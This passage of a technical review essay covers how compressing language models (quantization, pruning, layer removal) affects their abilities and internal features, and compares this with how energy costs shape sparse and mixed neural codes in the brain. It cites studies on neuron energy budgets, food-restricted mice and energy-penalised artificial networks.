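Training with low precision from the start gives better evidence of filling, because the model can adapt to coarse weights. In *Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared models of 74 to 595 million parameters trained with 4-bit weights to models of the same size trained at 16 bits. Going from 10 to 100 billion training tokens widened the gap in loss by 43% on average. The extra bits therefore helped more when there was more data, as one would expect if the 4-bit weights were running out of capacity.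 The gap grew much more slowly than in the Pythia formula.

A similar dispute concerns fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower task. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) found that longer training made models more easily harmed by changes to their weights. One explanation is that a model with no spare capacity has to give up old abilities to learn new ones. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) tested four models with a billion parameters each. Even when fine-tuning reached the same loss on the new data, models trained with smaller steps kept more of their old abilities. A lack of capacity can't explain that difference, since the models had the same number of parameters.

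### Do models waste their later layers?

A transformer layer adds its output to the list of numbers it receives. A later layer's output may depend heavily on this addition or hardly at all. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) skipped one layer at a time and measured how much later layers' outputs changed. They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 70B and used ten maths problems in most experiments.

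Skipping a layer in the first half substantially changed what later layers added, but the effect was much smaller for layers in the second half. The second-half layers still mattered for predicting the next token, but they had almost no effect on how the model processed later tokens. They seem to make largely independent adjustments to the next-token probabilities.

Csordás and colleagues did not find that questions with more steps rely on later layers, as they should if models used depth to solve problems step by step. They also trained linear maps to predict each layer's activations in a deep Qwen model from those of a shallower one. Layers at the same relative depth, such as the middle of each model, matched best. The deeper model seems to spread similar computations over more layers.

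In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) extended this work to Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They looked for the depth at which a model shifts from mainly building new features to refining its prediction. The fraction of layers before this shift changed little with model size, extra training on long reasoning, or task difficulty.

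The size of the supposedly wasted part depends on the measure. In the 32-billion-parameter instruction-following model, the transition on grade-school maths came 73% of the way through the layers by one measure and 95% by another. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable. In one small model, the transition came at layer 20 on one task and layer 1 on another by the same measure.

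Layers that do similar work can still be useful. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) concludes, as Liu and Gore do, that such layers probably average out one another's errors. Averaging uses depth inefficiently, but removing layers would still raise the loss.

This harm barely shows on some tests. In the half-depth Llama model from von Rad and colleagues' comparison, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell only from 61.4% to 60.9%, but accuracy on GSM8K fell from 76.8% to 30.0%. *Revisiting the Effectiveness of LLM Pruning for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reports that removing one or two layers, at most 7% of the parameters, harmed reasoning more than removing 10% or 20% of individual weights. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025) finds that models with missing layers get stuck in loops during long chains of reasoning, even if they do well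 on short tests.

### What compression does to features

A compressed model could keep its scores while representing information differently. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) tested this in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*. They removed half the weights of GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, using the pruning method Wanda. Sparse autoencoders trained on the original models rebuilt the pruned models' activations almost as well as autoencoders trained on the pruned models.

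A model's activations can be easy to reconstruct even when the model no longer works. Borobia and colleagues removed half the weights of Gemma 3 1B with the pruning method Wanda, which raised its perplexity from 64 to about 34,000. An autoencoder trained on the original model's activations still explained about 98% of the variance in the pruned model's activations.

Borobia and colleagues also trained new autoencoders on the pruned models and looked for features whose directions matched those in the original model. Rare features survived far more often than frequent ones. When the researchers removed the smallest 30% of Gemma 3 1B's weights, 76% of the rarest fifth of features had a match, compared with 15% of the most frequent fifth. The researchers suggest that frequent features share more weights with other features, so pruning is more likely to disrupt them.

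This result may come from how the autoencoders were trained. When Borobia and colleagues trained two autoencoders on the same model from different random starting weights, fewer than 4% of the features matched. The comparisons between original and pruned models seem to use autoencoders with the same starting weights. A rare feature gets few training updates, so its direction may stay close to its starting point in both autoencoders, and the feature would then count as having survived pruning. The matching features also had no greater effect on the model's output than the others.

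Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, avoids this problem by applying one fixed autoencoder to the original and the quantized model. A feature survives if its activations in the two models have a correlation above 0.9 on the same text. These are the results for Gemma-2-2B with simple rounding:

| Bits per weight | Change in perplexity | Features that survive (%) | Features with a correlation below 0.5 (%) |
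|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2.6% | 99.1 | 0 |
| 7 | −5.6% | 81.3 | 0 |
| 6 | +4.0% | 51.3 | 0 |
| 5 | +17.7% | 27.7 | 5.9 |
| 4 | +46.1% | 12.4 | 54.7 |

Rounding to 7 bits improved perplexity, although almost a fifth of the features changed noticeably. At 6 bits, nearly half had changed, but none had a correlation below 0.5, so rounding degraded features before it destroyed them. Features that never became strongly active were the most vulnerable. When Duan pruned the model until its perplexity was similar to that of the 6-bit version, the pruning damaged mostly the same features.

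These figures don't measure how much of the change affects the model's output, and noise in a weak feature may have little effect. They also leave out every feature active on fewer than one token in a thousand. The features most likely to share dimensions are rare, so the results provide little evidence about how compression affects many of them.

### What a good average can hide

A small increase in average loss doesn't show that the deleted weights were unused. If an ability matters for one token in 10,000 and compression raises the loss on those tokens by 5, the average loss rises by only 0.0005, even though the ability may have disappeared.

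Von Rad and colleagues conclude that compression preserves factual knowledge better than reasoning. Part of this difference arises because guessing earns points on multiple-choice tests. After Wanda pruning, Llama-3.1-8B scored 40.6% on MMLU, about 66% of its original score. But each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. The pruned model kept only 43% of the original model's advantage over guessing, similar to the 40% of its reasoning performance that it kept. Guessing does not explain the contrast in the half-depth model, whose MMLU score barely changed.

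Tests of reasoning may exaggerate the damage to a network, because small errors accumulate. If each of 30 steps has a 99% chance of being right, the whole answer has about a 74% chance of being right. At 97% per step, that chance falls to about 40%. A pruned model may also solve a problem but fail the test. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) describes pruned models that reach the correct answer but then repeat themselves without committing to it.

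Which weights are removed also matters. Methods like Wanda use a sample of text to estimate which weights are important. When von Rad and colleagues used examples of reasoning as the sample, pruned models' reasoning scores improved by up to 50%. Some of the original damage therefore came from removing the wrong weights rather than too many.

### Weights that are useful only during training

Weights that a trained model can do without may still have helped it learn. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs*, tested this by training a model with the Llama-3.1-8B design on 200 billion tokens, removing half its weights in various ways, and training what remained on another 50 billion. They compared the pruned models with models of the same final size trained from scratch. The figures are average accuracies on eight tests.

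| What pruning removed | Pruned, then retrained (%) | From scratch, 50 billion tokens (%) | From scratch, 250 billion tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single weights (Wanda) | 68.1 | 61.6 | 67.2 |
| Single weights (SparseGPT) | 67.5 | 61.9 | 66.3 |
| Neurons and attention heads (FLAP) | 66.5 | 57.7 | 65.1 |
| Width (Minitron) | 66.3 | 59.9 | 67.5 |
| Layers (Minitron) | 64.4 | 60.7 | 66.2 |

The pruned models did much better than smaller models trained from scratch on only 50 billion tokens, but they had also benefited from the large model's earlier training. When Xu and colleagues gave the smaller models the same total of 250 billion tokens, neither group did better than the other by more than two points. Models pruned by removing individual weights still had an advantage of about one point. This advantage didn't come from having more weights at the end, since they had as many non-zero weights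 as the models trained from scratch. Having more weights during training may have helped them find better ones.

But training the full model for 200 billion tokens takes almost twice as much arithmetic per token as training a half-sized dense one. For the versions that lost layers or width, the whole procedure therefore took about 1.6 times as much arithmetic as training from scratch on 250 billion tokens, and it gave slightly worse results. For those versions, the extra weights were useful mainly because engineers who already have a large model can get a good small one from it with much less new training.

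## How does the cost of energy shape codes in the brain?

A brain has to run on the energy an animal gets from food, whereas an engineer can supply an artificial network with as much electricity as it needs. The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass and uses about 20% of its resting energy. *Communication in Neuronal Networks* (Laughlin and Sejnowski, 2003) reports that the share is 2% to 10% in most animals. Much of this energy is used for signals between neurons, so a code saves energy if it uses fewer signals or signals that each take less energy.

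### What a signal costs

A biological neuron maintains a voltage across its membrane by pumping out sodium ions. Signals from other neurons arrive at synapses, where a chemical transmitter opens channels that let sodium in, which changes the voltage. If the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels along its axon, or output fibre, to thousands of other synapses. The neuron then has to pump the sodium out again, which takes one molecule of ATP, the cell's fuel, for every three ions.

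Attwell and Laughlin (2001), in *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*, used data on the anatomy and ion flows of rodent neurons to estimate where this energy goes. Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell (2012), in *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum*, revised the estimate for the cerebral cortex:

| Use of signalling energy | 2001 estimate (%) | 2012 estimate (%) |
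|---|---|---|
| Spikes | 47 | 21 |
| Currents in neurons that receive signals | 34 | 50 |
| Maintaining the resting voltage | 13 | 20 |
| Other, such as recycling transmitter | 6 | 9 |

The revision comes from changing one number, the amount of sodium that enters a neuron during a spike. Sodium flows in and potassium flows out, and any overlap wastes energy. The 2001 budget used a measurement from the squid giant axon, where four times the theoretical minimum amount of sodium enters. Later measurements in mammalian cortical neurons gave only 1.24 times the minimum. This lowered the estimated energy use of spikes by 69% and that of all signalling by 32%, so synapses now account for a larger share of the total.

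In the table, "spikes" covers only the pulse itself. Each spike also triggers currents at the synapses it reaches, so firing less often saves energy in both top rows. Housekeeping, such as replacing proteins, takes 25% to 50% of the brain's total energy, and neither budget includes it.

### How many neurons can be active at once?

In *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, Lennie (2003) scaled the 2001 energy estimates up to human neurons, which are larger and have more synapses. On this estimate, a single spike uses about 2.4 billion ATP molecules, including the energy for the currents it triggers in other neurons. Lennie then took the measured glucose consumption of the human cortex and subtracted the energy used for housekeeping and for maintaining resting voltages. The remainder, about 13% of the total, is enough for an average of 0.16 spikes per second in each neuron, or about one every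 six seconds.

Neurons that are busy with a task can fire much faster. If a strong signal means 10 spikes in a fifth of a second, or 50 per second, the share of neurons that can send one at the same time is

$$\frac{0.16}{50} \approx \frac{1}{312},$$

even if all the others are silent. Lennie's calculation uses the older, higher cost of spikes. With the 2012 correction, the same method gives about 0.22 spikes per second and 1 neuron in 230, which is still well under 1%. When Lennie instead pushed several uncertain assumptions towards cheaper spikes, the average rose to 0.94 per second, or about 1 neuron in 53. The limit also applies to the cortex as a whole. In visual cortex, Lennie estimates that between 1 neuron in 25 and 1 in 63 may be working during strong stimulation, but other regions then have to make do with less.

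A limit on activity doesn't by itself show that sparse activity is the best use of the energy. Laughlin and Sejnowski credit the detailed argument for this to Levy and Baxter, who compared how much a population of neurons can represent with what it costs. In a simple version, each of $n$ neurons is active with probability $a$, independently of the others. A resting neuron costs 1 unit of energy and an active one costs $c$ units more. The population can represent at most $n\,H(a)$ bits, where

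$$H(a) = -a\log_2 a - (1-a)\log_2(1-a),$$

and it uses $n(1+ca)$ units of energy. The number of bits per unit of energy is highest when

$$a = (1-a)^{c+1}.$$

If an active neuron uses no more energy than an inactive one, the best share of active neurons is one half. This share falls to about 16% if an active neuron uses 10 times as much energy ($c = 10$), and to 3% if it uses 100 times as much ($c = 100$). Lennie estimates that a strong signal uses more than 100 times as much energy as maintaining the resting voltage. Laughlin and Sejnowski report that published estimates put the best share between 1% and 16%.

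With $c = 100$, the sparse code represents about 2.5 times as many bits per unit of energy as a code with half its neurons active, but it needs almost five times as many neurons to represent the same information.

### From efficient coding to sparse coding

The efficient coding hypothesis holds that sensory neurons represent as much information about the environment as their limited resources allow. It predates these energy budgets and was first based on a limit other than energy. As Ramos, SaCouto and Wichert (2026) recount in *Binary Sparse Codes*, Horace Barlow argued in 1959 that the retina removes redundancy from images because only a limited number of nerve fibres lead out of the eye. For example, neighbouring points in an image usually have similar brightness, so signalling the differences between them avoids repetition. In 1961 Barlow extended the idea to other sensory pathways.

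Some redundancy is useful when signals are noisy, because repeated information helps average out the noise. In the early 1990s, Atick and Redlich worked out the best compromise between removing redundancy and reducing noise. In bright light, the best filter removes correlations between neighbouring points in an image, while in dim light it averages those points together. Retinal cells change their filtering in a similar way as the light level changes.

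These filters deal only with correlations between pairs of points, but natural images also contain larger structures, such as edges. In 1994 David Field argued that a sparse code suits such structures, with each neuron silent for most images and strongly active when its preferred pattern appears. In 1996 Olshausen and Field tested this on small patches of natural images. If $x$ is the list of brightness values in a patch, their method looks for a set of patterns $D$ and a list of strengths $z$ that minimise

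$$|x - Dz|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|.$$

The squared term is the error in rebuilding the patch from the patterns. The other term adds a penalty of $\lambda$ for each unit of activity, so the method uses only a few patterns for each patch. The patterns it learned were short edges at particular positions and angles, much like those that activate many neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process images. Sparse autoencoders for language models use the same basic idea.

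This result doesn't show that the brain uses sparse codes to save energy. The penalty favours low activity whatever the reason for imposing it, and it works well partly because natural images consist of patterns that are each rarely present. Another possible reason for sparse coding is that it increases how much the brain can remember. Ramos and colleagues describe a simple network that stores pairs of patterns by strengthening connections between neurons that are active together. It can store the most patterns when only about $\log_2 n$ of its $n$ neurons are active in each pattern, which is about 20 neurons in a network of a million. Sparse activity in the cortex is therefore consistent with the energy explanation but is weak evidence for it.

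### How a price on energy lowers the best firing rate

Johnson, Jones and Ratnam (2015), in *A minimum-error, energy-constrained neural encoder predicts an instantaneous spike-rate code*, approximate a neuron's energy use as a fixed baseline $b$ plus a cost $k$ for each spike. Suppose that a neuron represents a quantity by its firing rate $r$. The number of spikes varies randomly, and for a common kind of noise (Poisson noise) its variance equals its mean. The squared error, relative to the signal, then falls in proportion to $1/r$. If energy has a price $\lambda$, the total cost and the best rate are

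$$L(r) = \frac{A}{r} + \lambda\,(b + k r), \qquad r^* = \sqrt{\frac{A}{\lambda k}},$$

where $A$ measures how noisy the neuron is. If energy were free, the neuron should fire as fast as it can. Making energy four times as expensive halves the best rate and doubles the error.

*Efficient Neural Codes under Metabolic Constraints* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2016) limits average energy use rather than penalizing it, and looks for the response curve that gives the most information about a stimulus. When energy is plentiful and noise is constant, the best curve uses every response level equally often. Tightening the limit makes weak responses more common and strong ones rarer.

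Wang and colleagues also studied pairs of neurons that respond to the same quantity, such as contrast. A pair in which both neurons increase their activity with contrast uses twice as much energy for the same information as a pair in which one responds to increases and the other to decreases. The opposed pair can stay nearly silent for typical inputs. Many species have separate cells of these two kinds in the retina, and saving energy may be one reason. Here a shortage of energy favours using two neurons for one quantity, whereas a shortage of width in the toy models led networks to store two features in one dimension.

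Penalising energy use can also make neurons respond less consistently. In *Design principles for cost functions in optimal sensory coding*, Koren and Panzeri (2026) tuned simulated networks of spiking neurons to minimise either coding error alone or both coding error and energy use. Both versions tracked their input about equally well. The version that also minimised energy use fired slightly less, and its spike counts varied about twice as much between repetitions, which is closer to what researchers measure in the cortex.

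### What happens when food is short?

Changing an animal's energy supply comes closer to a causal test than comparing its neurons with an optimal model, because a match with the model doesn't show that energy caused it. Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues (2022), in *Neocortex saves energy by reducing coding precision during food scarcity*, restricted the food of adult male mice for two to three weeks, until they weighed 15% less. They let the mice eat their fill before recording from their visual cortex, so that short-term hunger would not affect the results.

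While the mice watched natural scenes, the excitatory currents at their synapses were 29% smaller than in well-fed mice, and the energy needed to reverse these currents was also 29% lower. Each open receptor channel let through less current. The neurons still fired about as often as in well-fed mice, because a given current changed their voltage more and their resting voltage was 6 to 7 millivolts closer to the firing threshold.

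These changes also made the neurons more sensitive to random fluctuations. Many neurons in this area respond best to edges or stripes at a particular angle. In the food-restricted mice, fluctuations more often pushed the voltage over the threshold at other angles, and the range of angles that activated a neuron became 32% broader. The researchers could still tell from the neurons' activity whether a mouse was watching an outdoor scene or the inside of a cage, but they could not tell similar scenes apart as well from this activity.

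In a swimming test, mice had to choose between two striped patterns to find a hidden platform. Food-restricted mice did as well as the others when the patterns differed by 10 degrees, but worse at 7.5 degrees. At 5 degrees, there was no statistically reliable difference between the groups.

Scarcity thus reduced the code's energy use and precision but did not make it sparser, because the neurons fired as often as before and responded to more angles. In the formula above, the firing rate $r$ stayed constant, and each spike used less energy but with more noise (a higher $A$). The energy per spike $k$ is lower only if it includes the synaptic currents that a spike triggers.

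Hung, Schwartz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Homeostatic Adaptation of Optimal Population Codes under Metabolic Stress* that models which only penalise firing can't explain this result. Their model keeps each neuron's average firing rate fixed and makes neurons noisier as energy falls. When the goal is to maximise information, a neuron's peak response is proportional to the energy budget, and the range of stimuli it responds to is inversely proportional to that budget. Cutting the budget by a quarter therefore lowers the peak by a quarter and widens the range by a third. The smallest difference that the neurons can reliably signal grows by at least half. But Hung and colleagues designed the model with the mouse results in mind, so its agreement with those results is not an independent test.

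The food-restricted mice had normal blood glucose after feeding, so their neurons were probably not short of fuel during the recordings. But the mice had low levels of leptin, a hormone that fat tissue releases. Ten days of extra leptin restored the precision of their neurons, even though their food was still restricted. The cortex therefore seems to switch to a code that uses less energy in response to a signal that the body's reserves are low. This is good evidence that brains give up precision to save energy over weeks, but it doesn't show that the need to save energy made cortical codes sparse during evolution.

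A follow-up study found a weaker response in females. Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues (2024), in *Sex-specific resilience of neocortex to food restriction*, compared new recordings from female mice with their earlier data from males:

| Change after food restriction | Males | Females |
|---|---|---|
| Leptin in the blood | −72% | −28% |
| Energy use in visual cortex | −24% | −12% |
| Selectivity for angles | −27% | −13% |

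None of the changes in females was statistically significant, but all were in the same direction as in males. The researchers say they had too few animals to compare the sexes directly and can't rule out a smaller effect in females. The females needed a stricter diet to lose the same share of their weight, so their weaker response fits the idea that the cortex reacts to leptin more than to missing calories.

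### Mixed selectivity and ease of readout

Saving energy doesn't explain every feature of the brain's codes. Many neurons in the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning and flexible behaviour, respond to combinations of variables, such as a particular picture under a particular task rule. Neuroscientists call this mixed selectivity, and they usually explain it by saying that it makes information easier for other neurons to read.

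Suppose a monkey sees one of two pictures, $x = 1$ or $x = -1$, under one of two rules, $y = 1$ or $y = -1$, and should press a button when $x = y$. If one neuron represents $x$ and another represents $y$, a later neuron that only adds up weighted inputs can't solve this task. Its total, $w_1 x + w_2 y + b$, would have to be positive when $x = y$ and negative otherwise. But the totals for the two matching pairs add up to $2b$, and so do the totals for the two non-matching pairs, so $b$ would have to be both positive and negative.

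One more neuron solves the problem. If $z$ is 1 when $x$ and $y$ are both 1, and 0 otherwise, then the sum

$$4z - x - y - 1$$

is 1 for matching pairs and −1 for the rest. The extra neuron adds no information, since $x$ and $y$ already determine $z$, and its spikes cost energy. A code that minimised only coding error and energy would leave it out. The mixing also has to be nonlinear, because a neuron that responds to $x + y$ would not help.

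Redundancy, which Barlow argued the brain should remove, may also make information easier to read out. Neurons add up their inputs over short periods, so they respond more strongly to spikes that arrive together. Koren and Panzeri review recordings from the cortex of mice making decisions about what they perceived. Correlated activity reduced the information in the neurons' responses, yet the correlations were stronger when the mice decided correctly.

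## Where does the comparison between parameter limits and energy limits hold, and where does it fail?

The brain's energy limit and an artificial network's parameter limit both force a tradeoff between accuracy and resource use. They have some effects in common, but they can produce different kinds of code. When there are enough neurons, limiting energy use tends to give each feature its own neurons, whereas having too few neurons per layer makes features share them.

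### What the two limits have in common

The earlier models of energy use and of weight decay have the same form. Each minimises

$$\text{error} + \lambda \cdot \text{cost},$$

where $\lambda$ is the price of one unit of cost. The cost is energy for a firing neuron and the squared size of the weights for weight decay. In both cases, a higher price leads to a cheaper and less accurate code.

Both brains and artificial networks can also take advantage of sparse features. *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) describes both with the same mathematics. It treats the activity of a group of neurons as a sum of feature directions, and uses compressed sensing to work out when the features can be recovered from that activity. As in the earlier section on capacity, recovery takes on the order of $k \log(n/k)$ neurons if $k$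 of the $n$ features are present at once.

An earlier version, *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025), illustrates the sum with an image model. The model received a picture of an elephant, a picture of a pink ball, and a picture of both. The activations for the two single pictures added up to roughly the activations for the combined one. Over ten such examples, the match was better than a baseline for the activations but not for the raw pixels. The paper also cites the same researchers' previous finding that weighted sums of neurons are easier to interpret, on average, than single neurons, both in artificial image networks and in recordings of real neurons' responses to images.

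However, the formula $k \log(n/k)$ has no term for energy. It applies to a brain area only if the area has fewer neurons than features, which is a shortage of width. Barlow's argument about the retina's limited nerve fibres was also about width. The shared mathematics therefore supports comparing width in brains with width in artificial networks, but not comparing energy with parameters.

### Networks that pay for activity

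Researchers can test the effect of an energy penalty by training an artificial network with one. Ali, Ahmad and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive coding is a consequence of energy efficiency in recurrent neural networks*, used networks whose neurons feed back to one another, so that earlier inputs affect later activity. The networks received images of handwritten digits in ascending order, starting again at zero after nine. Each of the 784 neurons received the brightness of one pixel through a connection that training could not change. The only training objective was to reduce the average size of each neuron's total input before the ReLU. This average stood in for the energy used by spikes and synapses.

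The networks learned to predict the next digit and cancel it. About 17 neurons became prediction units, which send inhibition that matches the expected image. Most of them were near the edges, where the pixels are nearly always black. Other neurons became error units, which respond differently when the wrong digit appears. Silencing the prediction units stopped the networks' predictions from improving over the sequence, and they stayed close to a median of all the digits. Models of predictive coding, the theory that the brain suppresses predictable input, usually have these two groups of neurons built in.

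The set-up explains much of this result. If $x$ is a neuron's fixed input from the image and $r$ is its input from other neurons, training minimises the average of

$$|x + r|.$$

The best possible value is $r = -x$, which requires predicting $x$. Ali and colleagues note that changing one sign turns their energy measure into a prediction error. They fixed the connections from the image because the network could otherwise have saved energy by ignoring its input.

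The result also depends on what counts as energy. When Ali and colleagues penalised only the neurons' outputs, activity fell further, but through very strong inhibitory connections. The extra energy used at the synapses exceeded the energy saved, and the predictions were much less precise.

Nortmann, Sulewski and Kietzmann (2025), in *Predictive remapping and allocentric coding as consequences of energy efficiency*, extended the method to eye movements. To simulate a gaze jumping around a scene, they gave their network seven patches of a photograph in sequence, along with the direction and length of each jump. The network learned to inhibit the patch that was about to appear. Although it received only relative movements, the researchers could read the absolute position of the gaze from its activity, explaining more than 90% of the variation. Silencing the 22 of its 4,096 neurons that were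 most important for this readout significantly raised the network's energy use, while silencing 22 random neurons made no notable difference. Networks trained instead to recognise objects did not develop this position code.

In *Energy optimization induces predictive-coding properties in a multi-compartment spiking neural network model*, Zhang, Chitic and Bohté (2025) added an energy penalty to a network of spiking neurons trained to classify handwritten digits. The penalty reduced spiking in every layer and raised the error rate from 1.83% to 2.41%. Larger penalties led to fewer spikes and lower accuracy. The neurons also responded differently to expected and unexpected images. But the energy measure was the voltage difference between two parts of each neuron, one that receives signals from the layer below and one that receives them from the layer above. The researchers acknowledge that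 one can also read this difference as a comparison of the two signals, so here too the penalty directly rewards prediction.

In these studies, networks of similar design behaved differently depending on whether training penalised energy use, so a parameter limit can't explain the difference. The studies show that an energy penalty can lead neurons to specialise. They are weaker evidence that the brain predicts its inputs to save energy, because each energy measure is so close to a prediction error.

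### Networks that pay for wiring

Long connections take up space in a brain and cost energy to build and maintain. Zhang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-inspired wiring economics for artificial neural networks*, gave 131 artificial neurons random positions on a circle and added a wiring cost to the training loss:

$$\text{error} + \eta \sum_{i,j} d_{ij}\,|w_{ij}|,$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between neurons $i$ and $j$, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight between them. The networks had fewer than 10% of the possible connections. During training, the method repeatedly deleted some connections and added others, favouring short ones, but kept the total number constant.

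As the penalty $\eta$ increased, accuracy at recognising human activities from sensor data sometimes rose at first, then levelled off and fell. The networks also formed modules, which are groups of neurons with many connections to each other and few to the rest of the network. The modules were most pronounced near the values of $\eta$ that gave the best accuracy. Removing a module harmed recognition of some activities much more than others, so the modules had partly specialised.

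A parameter limit can't produce this effect, because a connection to a neighbour uses one parameter, the same as a connection across the network. The number of connections didn't change in these experiments, only their length and strength. The gain in accuracy might come from penalising weights in general, although Zhang and colleagues report that the wiring penalty could also improve on two standard weight penalties.

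### Why an energy price can separate features

The networks above developed specialised neurons, but those experiments don't show whether an energy penalty would give each feature its own neuron. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) prove in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* that it does under certain conditions. One condition is that activity can't be negative, because a neuron can't fire fewer than zero spikes.

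Suppose that two independent features, $f_1$ and $f_2$, each vary between $-a$ and $a$ with an average of zero. For example, a text may be more or less formal than average. Two neurons could represent them in the rotated code from the earlier section on polysemantic neurons:

$$z_1 = 0.8 f_1 - 0.6 f_2 + b_1, \qquad z_2 = 0.6 f_1 + 0.8 f_2 + b_2.$$

The feature directions are at right angles, so a later layer can recover both features exactly. But each bias must be large enough to keep its neuron's activity from going below zero. The worst case for the first neuron is $f_1 = -a$ and $f_2 = a$, so $b_1$ must be at least $0.8a + 0.6a = 1.4a$. The second neuron needs the same bias. If each neuron instead represents one feature, with $z_1 = f_1 + b_1$ and $z_2 = f_2 + b_2$, a bias of $a$ is enough.

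Whittington and colleagues measure a neuron's energy as its average squared activity, which equals its variance plus the square of its bias. The variances have the same total in both codes, but the squared biases add up to $2 \times (1.4a)^2 = 3.92a^2$ in the mixed code and only $2a^2$ in the separate one. If all feature strengths between $-a$ and $a$ are equally likely, the variances add $0.67a^2$ to each total, so the mixed code uses 72% more energy.

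More generally, a neuron with weights $u$ and $v$ needs a bias of $a(|u|+|v|)$. Its square is

$$a^2\,(u^2 + v^2 + 2|u||v|).$$

The proof holds the total variance of the neurons fixed, because otherwise minimizing energy would silence every neuron. This also fixes the total of $u^2 + v^2$ over all neurons. The only part of the energy that can still change is $2|u||v|$, which is zero only if the neuron ignores one of the features. Energy is therefore lowest when no neuron responds to both.

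Fixing the variance doesn't ensure that the network represents every feature, because it could put all the variance into one. A second theorem also requires that data in which the features are mixed can be reconstructed from the neurons, using readout weights of a fixed total size. Under some further conditions, the lowest-energy code then represents every feature and keeps them separate.

Whittington and colleagues tested this with small linear networks that had 188 hidden neurons for six features. When activity was non-negative and the training included penalties on both activity and weights, each neuron came to represent mainly one feature. When they removed any of these three conditions, the neurons mixed features. Deeper networks with ReLUs also separated the features, but when the inputs were nonlinear functions of the features, only the later layers did so.

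### When the price stops separating features

A mixed code uses extra energy because its bias has to cover the worst case, when the features it mixes are all at their lowest together. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) shows that mixing can save energy if this never happens. For example, if two uncorrelated features each have a lowest value of −1, separate neurons need a bias of 1 each, and the squares of these biases add up to 2. A single neuron that adds the features needs a bias of 2, whose square is 4, if both can be at their lowest together. But if their sum never falls below −1.3, a bias of 1.3 is enough, and its square is only 1.69.

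In one example, removing a single data point changed the best code from separate to mixed. Nonlinear networks showed a similar pattern. Removing combinations of extreme values led to much more mixing than either removing ordinary combinations or making the features correlated while keeping the extremes.

Grid cells are neurons that fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves around. Their firing locations shifted towards rewards in one rodent experiment but not in another, perhaps because the animals in the first kept running along the same paths between rewards, so location and behaviour were closely linked. Whittington and colleagues reproduced both results in a model. When objects moved between environments, the model had separate neurons for location and for objects. When objects always stayed in the same places, the firing locations shifted towards them. The model was built to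 explain existing results, so it still needs to be tested on new ones.

The second theorem also has a narrower scope than Whittington and colleagues first thought. In a correction, they restrict it to linear codes and give a counterexample with ReLUs. Let $a = 1$, and let four neurons have the activities

$$\text{ReLU}(u),\quad \text{ReLU}(-u),\quad \text{ReLU}(v),\quad \text{ReLU}(-v),$$

where $u = (f_1+f_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $v = (f_1-f_2)/\sqrt{2}$. These neurons need no bias, because one neuron in each pair handles positive values and the other handles negative ones. Their average energy is 2/3, half that of the best linear code with the same number of neurons and the same total size of readout weights. Yet every neuron responds to both features.

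Four neurons can represent $f_1$ and $f_2$ separately in the same way, with one neuron for increases in each feature and one for decreases. Their squared activity is also 2/3, so it gives no reason to prefer either code for these opposed pairs, which resemble the pairs of cell types in the retina.

The choice of code matters again if energy is proportional to activity rather than to its square. If both features are always present and all strengths are equally likely, the mixed code with opposed pairs uses about 6% less energy than the separate one. If the features are so sparse that they almost never occur together, the mixed code uses 41% more, because a feature of strength 1 then activates one neuron at 1 in the separate code but two neurons at 0.71 each in the mixed code.

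Experiments fit this calculation. Whittington and colleagues found that penalising total activity separated six categories, only one of which was present at a time, but did not separate six features that varied all the time. Sparsity thus makes an energy penalty favour separate neurons, whereas in the toy models it made limited width favour shared ones.

### Opposite effects on rare features

Whittington and colleagues point out that a layer needs at least as many neurons as features to give each feature its own neuron. With fewer neurons, letting features share them is often better than dropping some features, as in the toy models. Whether features share neurons therefore depends partly on how many neurons the network has.

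The two limits also put different prices on rare features. A dedicated neuron with 1,000 incoming weights takes up 1,000 parameters, however often its feature occurs. In a brain, suppose that keeping a neuron ready costs 1 unit of energy and that a strong signal costs another 100, close to Lennie's estimate. If the feature is present with probability $p$, the neuron's average cost is

$$1 + 100p.$$

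A dedicated neuron uses 11 units of energy for a feature present in one input in ten, but only 1.1 for one present in one input in a thousand. When energy is scarce, rare features are therefore the easiest to give their own neurons. But when width is scarce, a dedicated neuron for a rare feature is a poor use of space because it's idle most of the time.

But brains don't have unlimited neurons. Even a silent neuron takes up space and some energy, so a brain has to balance its limited number of neurons against its limited energy. This could be one reason why some neurons represent single features and others represent mixtures. Another could be that mixed neurons can make information easier to read out. Klindt and colleagues leave open why codes spread over many neurons are common in areas that control movement but seem less common in visual areas.

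Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, explain such constraints by the freedoms they remove. Without any constraints, one can often scale a network's activity, rotate its feature directions or rearrange its neurons without changing what it computes. A penalty on energy use sets the scale, non-negative activity restricts rotation, and a penalty on wiring affects which neurons are neighbours. A limit on width alone removes none of these freedoms. Whittington and Dorrell believe that a few such constraints explain much about single neurons in the brain, but say that their thesis is "a long way from substantiated".

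### How the two costs arise

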